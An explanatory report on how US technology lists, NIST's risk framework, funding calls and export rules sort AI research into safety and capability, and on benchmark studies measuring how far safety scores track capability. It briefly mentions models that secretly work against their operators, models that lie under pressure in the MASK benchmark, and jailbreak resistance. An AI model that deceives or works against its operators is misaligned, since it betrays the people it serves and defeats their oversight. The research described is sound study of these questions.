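# Where official taxonomies draw the boundary between AI safety and AI capabilities

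## What the categories are for, and what "safety" and "capability" mean in them

Governments sort artificial intelligence (AI) research into official categories when they list critical technologies, invite grant applications, or decide which software and knowledge can be exported only with permission. Some categories use terms such as "safety", "assurance" or "trustworthy AI", while others name abilities, such as perception or planning. A project's category can determine whether it gets public money and whether its researchers may show their code to foreign colleagues.

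AI safety research is meant to stop AI systems from causing harm, whether by accident, through misuse or by acting against their operators' intentions. Capability is how well an AI system performs tasks in general, whatever their purpose. The two overlap because a system that makes fewer mistakes is often both safer and more useful. A capability gain is an improvement in general performance that comes with a piece of research, intended or not. A good deal of safety research brings such gains, and researchers have begun to measure their size.

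### Lists, funding calls and export rules

A technology list is a government's published list of technologies it considers critical or sensitive. Officials use it to steer funding, screen foreign investors and decide what needs protection. The current American list is an appendix to the *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026). By law, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy must submit this document after each new national security strategy. The list has fourteen areas, including hypersonics and nuclear energy, each with subfields. The subfields only illustrate an area's scope, so a project can belong to "AI and autonomy" without matching any of the twelve listed under it.

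Agencies "should" keep a dedicated focus on American leadership in the listed areas, which is a soft instruction within the executive branch. The list appropriates no money and forbids no exports, but it has indirect force. In the same strategy, the White House tells agencies to prioritise the listed areas when they form partnerships with companies and to develop rapid funding for them. It also plans to ask Congress to give the committee that screens foreign investment wider powers over critical technologies.

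Funding calls affect researchers more directly. An agency such as the US National Science Foundation writes the call, and the wording determines which proposals are eligible for funding. Researchers don't have to apply, but those who accept a grant must also accept its conditions.

An export control forbids transferring listed goods, software or knowledge abroad or to foreigners, or requires a licence to do so. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the Export Administration Regulations, which cover most civilian and dual-use items. These regulations are binding law, and violators can be fined or imprisoned. A phrase like "AI security" may therefore signal encouragement in a technology list and set a condition of eligibility in a funding call, while in an export regulation it could identify something that nobody may send abroad without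 a licence.

### An official vocabulary that already mixes the two

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. The framework's central term is trustworthiness, which in standards and law usually means a set of properties. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter that defines the terms, lists safety as one of seven properties. The other six are privacy, fairness, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, and validity and reliability, which all the others depend on.

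NIST calls "valid and reliable" a necessary condition of trustworthiness and draws it as the base for the other characteristics. A system is valid if it demonstrably meets the requirements of its intended use, and reliable if it performs as required, without failing, for a stated time under stated conditions. Accuracy and robustness both contribute to validity. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance when inputs are unusual or chosen by an attacker, and NIST treats "generalizability" as another word for it. Generalisation, meaning good performance on data that a model did not see in training, is more or less the central aim of machine learning, so progress towards that aim is also, in NIST's terms, progress in trustworthiness.

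Treating accuracy as part of trustworthiness makes sense for a risk manager. A hospital has no use for a diagnostic system that is well documented, private and secure but usually wrong, and NIST includes systems of this kind among its examples of undesirable ones. The vocabulary is much less helpful for sorting research, which NIST did not design it to do, because nearly any team that raises a model's accuracy can truthfully report that it has improved a trustworthiness property.

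The entry for "safe" is far narrower than the bundle. It defines a safe system as one that does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. This definition fits accidents well, but misuse appears mainly under security and resilience, and a system that secretly works against its operators has no entry of its own. Someone who looked only under "safe" would miss a large part of what AI safety researchers study.

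AI researchers and NIST use "interpretability" differently. Researchers usually mean working out how a model produces its outputs by studying its internals. NIST calls an account of those mechanisms "explainability" and uses "interpretability" for the meaning of an output in the context of the system's purpose. So a grant officer and an applicant can agree that a project concerns interpretability but have different kinds of work in mind.

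NIST took its definitions of accuracy, reliability, robustness and safety from *Trustworthiness* (2022), a technical specification by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *Trustworthiness* defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". This definition does not favour safety over performance, because stakeholders can expect high capability as well as safety. A patient may expect a system to do no harm, while an army may expect it to find its targets.

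The phrase also requires that somebody be able to check the system, which NIST's seven headings do not make explicit. Assurance is the work of meeting this requirement by measuring, testing and documenting a system so that others have grounds to rely on it. Unlike safety research, assurance need not make a system less dangerous. An audit may only establish that a system performs badly, or that it performs very well at something harmful.

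Neither vocabulary is quite settled. The July 2022 edition of the ISO/IEC specification is still the published one and has reached the stage "close of review". NIST offers version 1.0 of its framework for download on its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, where it also says that a revision is under way and announces an April 2026 concept note for a companion profile on critical infrastructure. Part of the reason for the revision is political. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Those deletions could plausibly affect the fairness entry, but they give no reason to expect a change to validity and reliability.

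On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to write "superintelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* notes that existing legal definitions stay as they are for now. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) reported in December that some agencies still wrote "AI", and that the new word ordinarily refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. NIST's *Trustworthy and responsible SI* uses the new term but keeps the same seven building blocks, with validity and reliability at the top.

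### Four sample projects

Four research projects show how hard the sorting is. They are invented, but each resembles work that laboratories do routinely.

A team wants a camera system for cars to stay accurate in rare conditions, such as fog, low sun, or a pedestrian carrying a mattress. Cars with such a system should hit fewer people. But the method is simply better recognition, so it would work just as well in a warehouse robot or a guided weapon, and a buyer who didn't care about safety would still want it.

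In training on human preferences, people compare pairs of answers from a language model and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. If the people prefer honest answers and refusals of dangerous requests, the finished model is less likely to help with a poisoning or mislead its operator. The same procedure also helps turn a model that only continues whatever text a user types into an assistant that follows instructions. Because one training run can produce both results, it is hard to say which part of the work is safety.

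An interpretability tool might show an engineer which internal signals lead a model to approve a loan or conceal an error. This may help the engineer find a hidden fault before release. The same understanding can also help the engineer make the model fail less, or remove unused parts so that it runs faster. NIST observes that explainable systems are easier to debug and monitor. Debugging may serve oversight, as monitoring does, or performance, or both.

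The last project is a test suite for dangerous abilities. Its tasks measure, for example, how much a model could help someone break into a power company's network. Developers can use the results to decide whether to hold the model back or add safeguards. The suite could also be used to improve capabilities, although it changes no model by itself and so looks like the clearest case of safety work among the four. Tasks with automatic scoring are good training material, so a developer who wanted a better hacking model could train on the suite until the model's scores went up.

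### Four ways to draw the line

Officials who want to separate safety from capability have, broadly, four tests available, and the sample projects come out differently under each.

A purpose test classifies research by its stated aim. It is easy to apply and reflects a real difference, since people who set out to prevent harm tend to choose different problems. NIST describes one publicly funded institute, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society at the University of Maryland, almost entirely by its aim of moving AI practice away from a focus on technological innovation and towards ethics, human rights and marginalised communities. But applicants for funding write their own statements of aims, so the camera team can truthfully describe its work as accident prevention to one agency and as all-weather perception to another. And once a method is public, anyone may use it for any purpose,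 whatever its original aim.

A property test classifies research by the property it improves. NIST's seven properties can serve as the list, and European Union law requires several similar properties of certain systems. A reviewer can apply the test from the subject matter alone, without guessing at motives. But the test fails because a great deal of ordinary capability research qualifies as safety research if accuracy and robustness are on the list. A list can also leave things out, such as teaching a model to follow its operators' intentions, which has no obvious place among NIST's seven unless validity is read broadly enough to include it. And governments can edit such lists, as the 2025 instruction to NIST shows.

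An effect test is based on whether the research also raises capability, whatever its aim and whatever property it improves. This test comes closest to addressing the worry that safety money will pay for stronger AI, and one National Science Foundation programme included such a condition in its call. It is also the hardest to administer, because reviewers judge a proposal before the results exist. They need an agreed measure of general performance and a limit on how much gain is acceptable. A strict effect test would reject the camera project even if the project saved many lives, because its safety benefit and its capability gain are the same improvement.

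Threshold tests replace judgement with a number, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, or the model's rank among the world's best. Their advantage is that two officials will reach the same answer. But the number is only a proxy for danger, and a computation threshold soon becomes outdated because better methods let later developers reach the same ability with less computation. The number also doesn't show what anyone is doing with the model, so a team that trains a very large model to refuse dangerous requests falls on the same side of the threshold as a team that trains one to comply.

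| Project | Purpose test | Property test (NIST's list) | Effect test | Threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision in rare conditions | Safety, if the proposal is about accidents | Trustworthiness: accuracy, robustness | Capability | Probably below the line, as the model is small |
| Training on human preferences | Safety, if the aim is to prevent harmful answers | Unclear; validity is the nearest fit | Capability, if general usefulness rises | Depends on the size of the model |
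| Interpretability tool | Safety, if the aim is oversight | Trustworthiness: explainability | Safety, until someone uses the findings to improve a model | Depends on whether the rule reaches tools for large models |
| Test suite for dangerous abilities | Safety | Improves no property directly; supports verification | Safety, unless someone trains on it | Outside, as it is not a model |

In practice, officials mix the tests. A call for proposals can require a safety purpose and also exclude capability gains, and a technology list can include a property alongside an ability without stating any test.

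### How export controls work

Export law relies mostly on technical description. BIS maintains the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories, including electronics and computers. Each category has the same five product groups, two of which are software and technology. In these rules, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as a design or a set of instructions. Each entry on the list has a code, for instance 3A001, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components.

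To find out whether an item needs a licence, the exporter first compares its technical specifications with the entries. According to BIS's *What is an ECCN?*, exporters can also ask the manufacturer or BIS for the item's classification code (ECCN). An item that falls under the regulations but matches no entry is labelled EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence. The exceptions concern embargoed countries, suspect recipients and forbidden uses. Export control therefore takes account of the recipient's purpose, but an exporter's wish to make AI safer doesn't affect the classification.

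A transfer can count as an export even if nothing crosses a border. BIS's *Export* (2016) includes the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, usually called a "deemed export", and treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a national laboratory at Stanford, gives visual inspection, conversation and hands-on training as examples of release. Universities and research institutes are among the typical users of deemed export licences, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. The rule exempts US permanent residents and certain protected groups. If source code matched an entry that required a licence for a doctoral student's home country, a supervisor in California would need that licence before letting the student read it.

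The definition covers source code, the program as people write it, but not object code, the version a machine runs. It has no separate term for model weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run a trained model. The wording dates from June 2016, when few people thought a government might want to control a file of such numbers.

Two exclusions keep most academic work outside these regulations. Unclassified technology and software are excluded once they are publicly available with no restriction on sharing them further. eCFR's *Published*, the regulation's text as of August 2026, lists open conferences, libraries and public websites as ways to publish. It also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm sent to co-authors, editors or reviewers, provided that the sender intends it to be made public if accepted. Some encryption software and some computer files for making firearms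 remain controlled even after publication.

The other exclusion is for fundamental research. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* applies it to results that the researchers intend to publish and are free to. A sponsor may check a draft for its own confidential information, or for patentable ideas if the delay is temporary. Researchers who accept other limits on publication, for commercial or national security reasons, generally lose the exclusion until the limits end. The exclusion also covers only what the research produces, so controlled technology given to researchers for their work stays controlled. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* tells staff that whether the exclusion applies depends on sponsors' terms and government restrictions as well as on the nature of the research.

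Both exclusions favour openness, which can disadvantage safety work. The camera team can publish its method, including the capability gain, and stay outside the regulations. The team with the test suite may have good safety reasons to keep its tasks secret, because they could guide an attacker and a model trained on them would no longer get a reliable score. Once that team decides to withhold the suite, the software in it becomes subject to the regulations. The team may still not need a licence if the software matches no entry on the control list and goes to an ordinary recipient, but it has to check.

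## How far safety research also raises capability

An effect test needs a measure of how much safety work also raises general performance. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the main attempt to provide one. It examines whether models that are better in general also score better on safety benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of questions or tasks. Where they do, a developer can build a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

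### One capability score from twelve benchmarks

The team scored 26 chat models, which are tuned for conversation, on twelve ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled every column to mean 0 and variance 1 so that no benchmark would dominate because of its units. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across the models. If B is the rescaled table and PC₁ the list of weights, the capability score of model *i* is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. This score captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. In a separate run on 27 base models, which lack the conversational tuning, it captured 78.3%.

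Next they ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety benchmark, reversing some scores so that higher always meant safer. Spearman's correlation between two such rankings is 1 if they agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose that four models take two capability tests and two safety tests, with these invented results:

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Truthfulness | Attacks resisted |
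|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.33 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 10 | −1.07 | 45 | 90 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 0.32 | 40 | 80 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 2.08 | 60 | 60 |

With two capability tests whose scores tend to rise together, each test gets a weight of 1/√2. Model D is 1.34 standard deviations above average in knowledge and 1.60 in mathematics, so its score is (1.34 + 1.60)/√2, or about 2.08. Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On truthfulness, only B and C swap places, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. On resistance to attacks, the most capable model does worst, Σd² is 14 and the correlation is −0.4. Building a model more like D could therefore be enough to raise the truthfulness score, but it wouldn't improve resistance to attacks.

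### High and low correlations

In the real data, Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the twelve capability benchmarks correlated with the capability score at between 0.62 and 0.90, partly because they go into it. Around half of the safety benchmarks turned out to be closely tied to capability. The main results for chat models were:

| Area | What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
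|---|---|---|
| Alignment with preferences | Quality of conversation (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Alignment with preferences | Users' votes between two models (Chatbot Arena) | 0.62 |
| Machine ethics | Recognising moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Machine ethics | Restraint in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Machine ethics | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Truthfulness | Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
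| Oversight of very capable systems | Graduate science questions (GPQA) | 0.78 |
| Bias | Stereotypes in paired sentences (CrowS-Pairs) | 0.29 |
| Robustness | Logic questions written to fool older models (ANLI) | 0.82 |
| Robustness | Resisting human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Weapons-related knowledge | Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.86 |

Training computation alone gave a similar result. It correlated with TruthfulQA scores at 0.83 among the 21 models for which the team could estimate it.

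In these data, the close counterpart to the previous section's camera project is ImageNet-A, a collection of ordinary photographs that vision models often misclassify. Scores on it correlated at 0.98 with plain recognition accuracy. Resistance to images that an attacker has altered pixel by pixel correlated with accuracy at −0.42, in a set of models most of which were trained to withstand such attacks. NIST's definition of robustness covers both, so a property test based on it would admit both kinds of work despite their opposite relations to capability.

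The figure for weapons-related knowledge is negative largely because the team scored a capability test in reverse, counting each correct answer against the model. The benchmark still resists safetywashing, since nobody can improve the score by building a stronger model. The team left out transparency research, which has no well-established benchmarks, so there is no figure for the interpretability tool.

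How closely a safety property tracks capability can depend on the metric. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. When calibration was measured directly, as root-mean-square calibration error, its correlation with accuracy across chat models was only 0.20. With the Brier score, a common alternative, the correlation was 0.96. The Brier score adds the squared calibration error to a refinement term, the average of p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers at a given confidence. If two models are perfectly calibrated, one always 60% confident and the other always 90%, their refinement terms are 0.24 and 0.09. The more accurate model therefore gets the lower (better) Brier score, although the two are equally well calibrated.

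Ren and colleagues also suspect that some researchers describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers. They offer no data on how often this happens, but such mislabeling is the obvious weakness of classifying research by its purpose.

### What later measurements confirm and revise

The 2024 data come from models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, which are now far behind the best. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and largely confirmed the pattern. Model rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour followed capability rankings more closely than they followed one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relation to capability was strongly negative. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

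BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. In one analysis, accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks.

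Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks graded by a language model resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did. Some of the gap between jailbreak tests and multiple-choice tests, for example, may therefore come from how they are scored.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how far the link between safety and capability scores depends on the metric and the sample of models. It tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for agents, meaning models that act through software tools. In one of these, R-Judge, a model has to pick out unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. The headline R-Judge score correlated at 0.76 with a broad knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared correlated at only 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 when the team had tested just nine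 models. The 2024 study tested 26 chat models, many of them from the same families, and with 26 models a correlation below about 0.4 is hard to tell from zero. Its high correlations are reliable enough, but the modest ones, such as those for bias and jailbreaks, deserve little weight on their own.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures a model's honesty separately from the accuracy of its beliefs. Across 27 models, training computation correlated with accuracy at 0.87 and with honesty at −0.60, so models trained with more computation tended to know more but lie more under pressure. TruthfulQA doesn't separate the two, because a model that knows more facts scores better whether or not it is inclined to lie.

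*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models use dangerous abilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measures general capability by Chatbot Arena rating, which Ren and colleagues had examined a year earlier as an alignment benchmark. Researchers evidently disagree about whether that rating measures safety or capability.

Capability can't explain all of the variation in safety. In an enlarged set of 41 models, Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which organisation had developed them. They don't claim to know why. A benchmark that is independent of capability is also not necessarily a good one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found several kinds of serious shortcomings.

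### From a correlation to the effect of a project

A grant officer can't use these figures to predict what a particular project will do. The correlations compare finished models, which differ in size, training data and much else, while a project usually changes one thing. A team might make a model more truthful without making it better at mathematics, even though the two rise together across models. A team working on jailbreaks, where the correlation is low, might find a training method that improves the model's capabilities in general.

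The usual remedy is to compare the same model with and without the new method. Ren and colleagues accept that this can work, but they doubt that developers will keep doing it once a benchmark becomes popular and they want a higher score by any means. That is a reasonable worry about company announcements, but a funding agency could make the comparison a condition of the grant.

Rank correlations also don't measure the size of an improvement. A safety score could rise with every increase in capability and still improve by only one point between the weakest model and the strongest. The 2024 study calls the size of the improvement the "slope", but a reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary by members of the team, complained that the methods section never mentions the term.

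Some properties matter for safety but improve with scale anyway. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to leave these alone and work on problems that larger models won't solve. This seems right for a charity that wants its next grant to make the most difference, but it is less helpful to a regulator who has to decide this year whether a car may drive in fog. Scale may eventually produce a camera system that recognises a pedestrian carrying a mattress, but people can die in the meantime, and the improvement may stop short of what a safe car needs.

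Useful safety work may have to improve performance. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which discusses routes from human-level to superhuman AI, suggests that alignment difficulties may hold back capability, because people can't make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems in automated research or in products. If that is right, solving an alignment problem removes an obstacle to more capable AI, and a strict test that classifies research by its effect on capability would reject successful alignment research.

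The counterargument is that capability brings its own dangers. The 2024 data suggest that models that avoid more misconceptions also have more knowledge of weapons, so a gain in truthfulness that comes from general capability may not reduce overall risk. A project that raises capability can still count as safety work, but someone has to ask whether the gain would have come anyway and what else the stronger model can do.

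### How preference training became a commercial method

Training on human preferences began as an answer to a problem in alignment. Developers often can't write down a formula for what they want, and a system that pursues a slightly wrong formula may do harm. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed training a system on people's comparisons of short video clips of its behaviour. Later versions of the method use written answers instead of clips. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which it is hard to write a good formula. Even in this early demonstration, the method gave a system a new ability.

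The commercial value of preference training became plain in 2022, when Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The team presented the work as alignment, and the trained models were also more truthful and somewhat less toxic. In the same year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that preference training improved their larger models on almost all of their language tests. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT, which it released that November, and preference training soon became a normal part of making an assistant.

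Ren and colleagues list the objection that "alignment" through training on human preferences is mostly "business alignment". The people who compare answers tend to prefer working code and competent summaries, so training a model on their choices partly trains it to be competent. Some of the study's data support this objection. On MT-Bench, a benchmark designed to reflect human preferences, some of the best base models outscored many chat models, so raw capability could make up for missing conversational tuning. Chat models were also worse calibrated than base models, with an error 11.5% higher on average. However, chat tuning usually involves more than preference training, which may not be the only cause of the worse calibration.

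Developers still use the method to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, so the safety purpose was not a pretence. A funding officer who applied a purpose test in 2017 would have classified the work correctly according to its aims. An officer who applied an effect test would have had little evidence, because the products that made the method valuable didn't exist yet.

### Which areas a rival could share

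Governments face the same problem when they consider joint safety research with a rival, since a capability gain would then go to the other side as well. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite preference training as a safety technique that also improves performance. They then judge four areas of work, none of which is a training method, by four risks:

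| Area | Advances capability worldwide | Advances a rival's capability | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a rival openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

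Verification means checking claims about a system, such as how much computation a training run used. It mostly confirms what the parties have already declared, though inspectors might learn about a data centre's hardware or security. Protocols turn existing knowledge into agreed procedures, such as those for reporting incidents. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software, which a partner can use for other purposes or tamper with.

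Evaluations can be riskier than they seem because testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which is valuable in evaluations but also raised performance on many tasks. Some developers now build this instruction into their reasoning models. Like the sample test suite, such evaluations can also guide someone who wants a dangerous model. A respondent quoted in *Expert Survey* (2025) similarly worried that dual-use advances could offset the safety benefits of research that forecasts when new abilities will emerge.

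The team rates verification and protocols as easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though it doesn't advise against cooperation in the harder areas. The ratings are based on argument, not measurements, and cover only a small part of the field, leaving out interpretability and training methods. Verification and protocols rate well largely because they don't require changing or probing a model, which makes them closer to assurance than to research that would make a model behave better.

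### How much AI research counts as safety research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, has tried to count AI safety papers. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that ETO found 2% of AI research overall was about safety. The share was 5% of the 172,621 papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021, or roughly 8,600 papers, and 1% for China.

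These shares depend on judgement in both the numerator and the denominator. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that the staff wrote their own definition because no authoritative one exists. Analysts labelled papers as safety or not, revised the definition over several rounds, and then built a classifier from their labels. The total number of AI articles is also uncertain because there is no universally accepted way to identify one, as ETO's *New features* acknowledges. A broader definition of AI lowers the safety share even if the number of safety papers stays the same.

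A low share can still amount to a large number of papers. ETO's *AI safety*, a page of article counts for 2019 to 2024, lists Carnegie Mellon University with 646 English-language safety articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494.

Which papers count as AI safety research depends on the definition. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose analysts helped ETO with its definition, describes AI safety as research to "identify, prevent, and mitigate unintended behavior in AI systems". That description covers research on cameras that miss pedestrians, assistants that mislead their users, and tools for finding hidden faults. A test of how well a model helps an attacker fits badly, because the attacker intends that behaviour.

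Ren and colleagues would restrict the term "AI safety" to research goals that are empirically separable from general capability. By that standard, the camera project would not count, and neither would preference training, at least on the benchmarks available in 2024. The test of whether a model helps attackers would count, and the interpretability tool can't be classified until someone measures whether it is separable.

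## The US critical technologies list, 2020 to 2026

The White House has published four versions of the Critical and Emerging Technologies List since October 2020, and none separates safety research from research that makes AI more capable. Safety work first appeared in the second version, as one of several kinds of AI in which the United States wants to lead, and it has kept that status since. Its wording has changed considerably, and similar wording appears in the documents that guide federal research funding.

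### Four versions of the AI entry

| Version | Areas | Subfields under AI | Subfields closest to safety | Place of autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 20 | None | None | Separate area |
| February 2022 | 19 | 7 | "Safe and/or secure AI" | Separate area, with robotics |
| February 2024 | 18 | 10 | "AI assurance and assessment techniques"; "Technologies for improving AI safety, trust, security, and responsible use" | Separate area, with robotics |
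| August 2026 | 14 | 12, including autonomy | "Interpretability and control"; "Adversarial robustness and AI security" | Same area as AI |

The first version is an annex to the White House's *National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2020). Departments named the technologies that mattered most to their missions, and National Security Council staff listed the twenty areas in alphabetical order. AI appears without further detail, between agricultural technologies and autonomous systems. The strategy has a heading for "technology risk management", but it covers technologies that are too widespread or too immature for officials to know what they mean for national security, and doesn't address accidents or misuse.

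The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, added subfields to the list in its *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2022). Experts from 18 departments, agencies and White House offices spent a year choosing subfields that their organisations thought might be critical to national security. They were not asked to consider whether a subfield made AI safer or more powerful.

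The council tried to list core technologies and to avoid "performance characteristics". It also left out aims that apply to every technology, such as responsible development, and supporting needs such as test facilities. The law firm Milbank described the first of these omissions as deliberate in *Updated Critical and Emerging Technologies List & CFIUS Critical Technology Determinations* (2022). "Safe and/or secure AI" fits the council's rules poorly, because safety is more a characteristic of a system than a technology. Presumably at least one agency regarded it as a field in its own right. The "and/or" also broadens the entry, since research that protects a model from theft would qualify even if the model remained dangerous to its users.

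Of the council's lists, the National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024) was the most favorable to safety researchers. It came a few months after President Biden's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The council removed responsible development and test facilities from its examples of what the list excluded, leaving only a skilled workforce. A new entry for assurance placed testing and assessment at the same level as deep learning. The other new entry names four aims and no method, so any technology that serves one of those aims can qualify.

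In August 2026 the White House merged AI with autonomy. Machine learning, deep learning and reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards) lost their separate entries, perhaps because they had become too general to single out. The White House also removed the words "safety", "trust", "responsible use" and "assurance" from the AI entry, but added "assurance" to the entry on the security of computing supply chains. Interpretability is now listed with foundation models, swarms and "autonomous command and control", which in 2024 was listed under uncrewed vehicles.

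Since the aim is leadership in the whole AI area, officials who use the list don't have to decide whether a project is about safety or capability. Safety and capability teams both fall within the area and have the same status. The list includes no test of a project's effects, and a capability gain would, if anything, count in the project's favour.

### What a listing does

The first three versions of the list are mostly informational. The 2020 White House strategy set out actions that officials would consider or undertake, including making sure that export law covers "appropriate aspects" of the listed technologies. A senior official told reporters at the time that the Commerce Department would remain the lead agency for export controls and that the strategy was meant to coordinate departments, Inside Defense reported. In both 2022 and 2024, the National Science and Technology Council warned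 against reading the list as a priority list for "either policy development or funding", but said agencies "may consult" it when they plan research, compete for international talent or protect sensitive technology.

In *Biden Administration Updates List of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2022), the law firm Arnold & Porter nevertheless told readers that the list would help guide export controls, the screening of foreign investment and domestic investment policy.

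The 2026 version replaces "may" with "should", although an agency can still neglect a listed subfield without breaking the law. Agencies should keep a dedicated focus on the listed areas and, in national security research, prioritize security uses of them. To match the stronger verb, the White House limited the list to technologies that are or may become "critically important" to national security, which is meant to exclude some that are relevant or even important.

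Being listed also draws attention from officials who protect research. For federally funded research in general, the White House proposes automated vetting of proposals, continued monitoring of some projects, and a ban on fundamental research funding for high-risk entities, including companies on a US list of Chinese military companies. It also wants protections tailored to particular fields, and cites an FBI-led team that works with quantum researchers as an example. A similar team for AI would presumably cover university groups that study interpretability as well as those that build foundation models.

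The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can examine foreign investments for risks to national security, and the White House wants it to weigh American technology leadership too. A foreign buyer of a start-up that makes interpretability tools could therefore face the objection that the government has called the field critical. But the list doesn't determine which deals CFIUS may review, since the White House has to ask Congress for wider powers. A separate programme restricts American investment abroad in areas including AI, and the strategy again makes no exception for companies that work on safety.

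The effects on talent are more favorable. The White House wants more scholarships and fellowships in the listed technologies, and wants agencies to use their existing powers to recruit leading scientists from around the world. Doctoral students working on interpretability or drone swarms could both benefit.

### Where the new words came from

The vocabulary changed elsewhere in the government more than a year before it changed in the list. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stay within NIST. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had for too long served as a guise for censorship and regulation.

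The new centre's tasks include testing models for abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It is also meant to improve the security of AI systems, compare American systems with those of rivals, and oppose foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome. Testing for dangerous abilities is safety research by any ordinary definition, but other parts of the field are harder to find in the task list. For instance, covert, malicious behaviour appears only as something that an adversary's AI system might contain, and the list does not include the possibility that an American model might work against its own operators.

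Outsiders disagreed about how much had changed. In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, took the opposite view. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presented the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". The task list supports ARI's view on weapons and hacking. Carvao's reading fits better for harms unrelated to national security, such as bad medical advice from an AI assistant.

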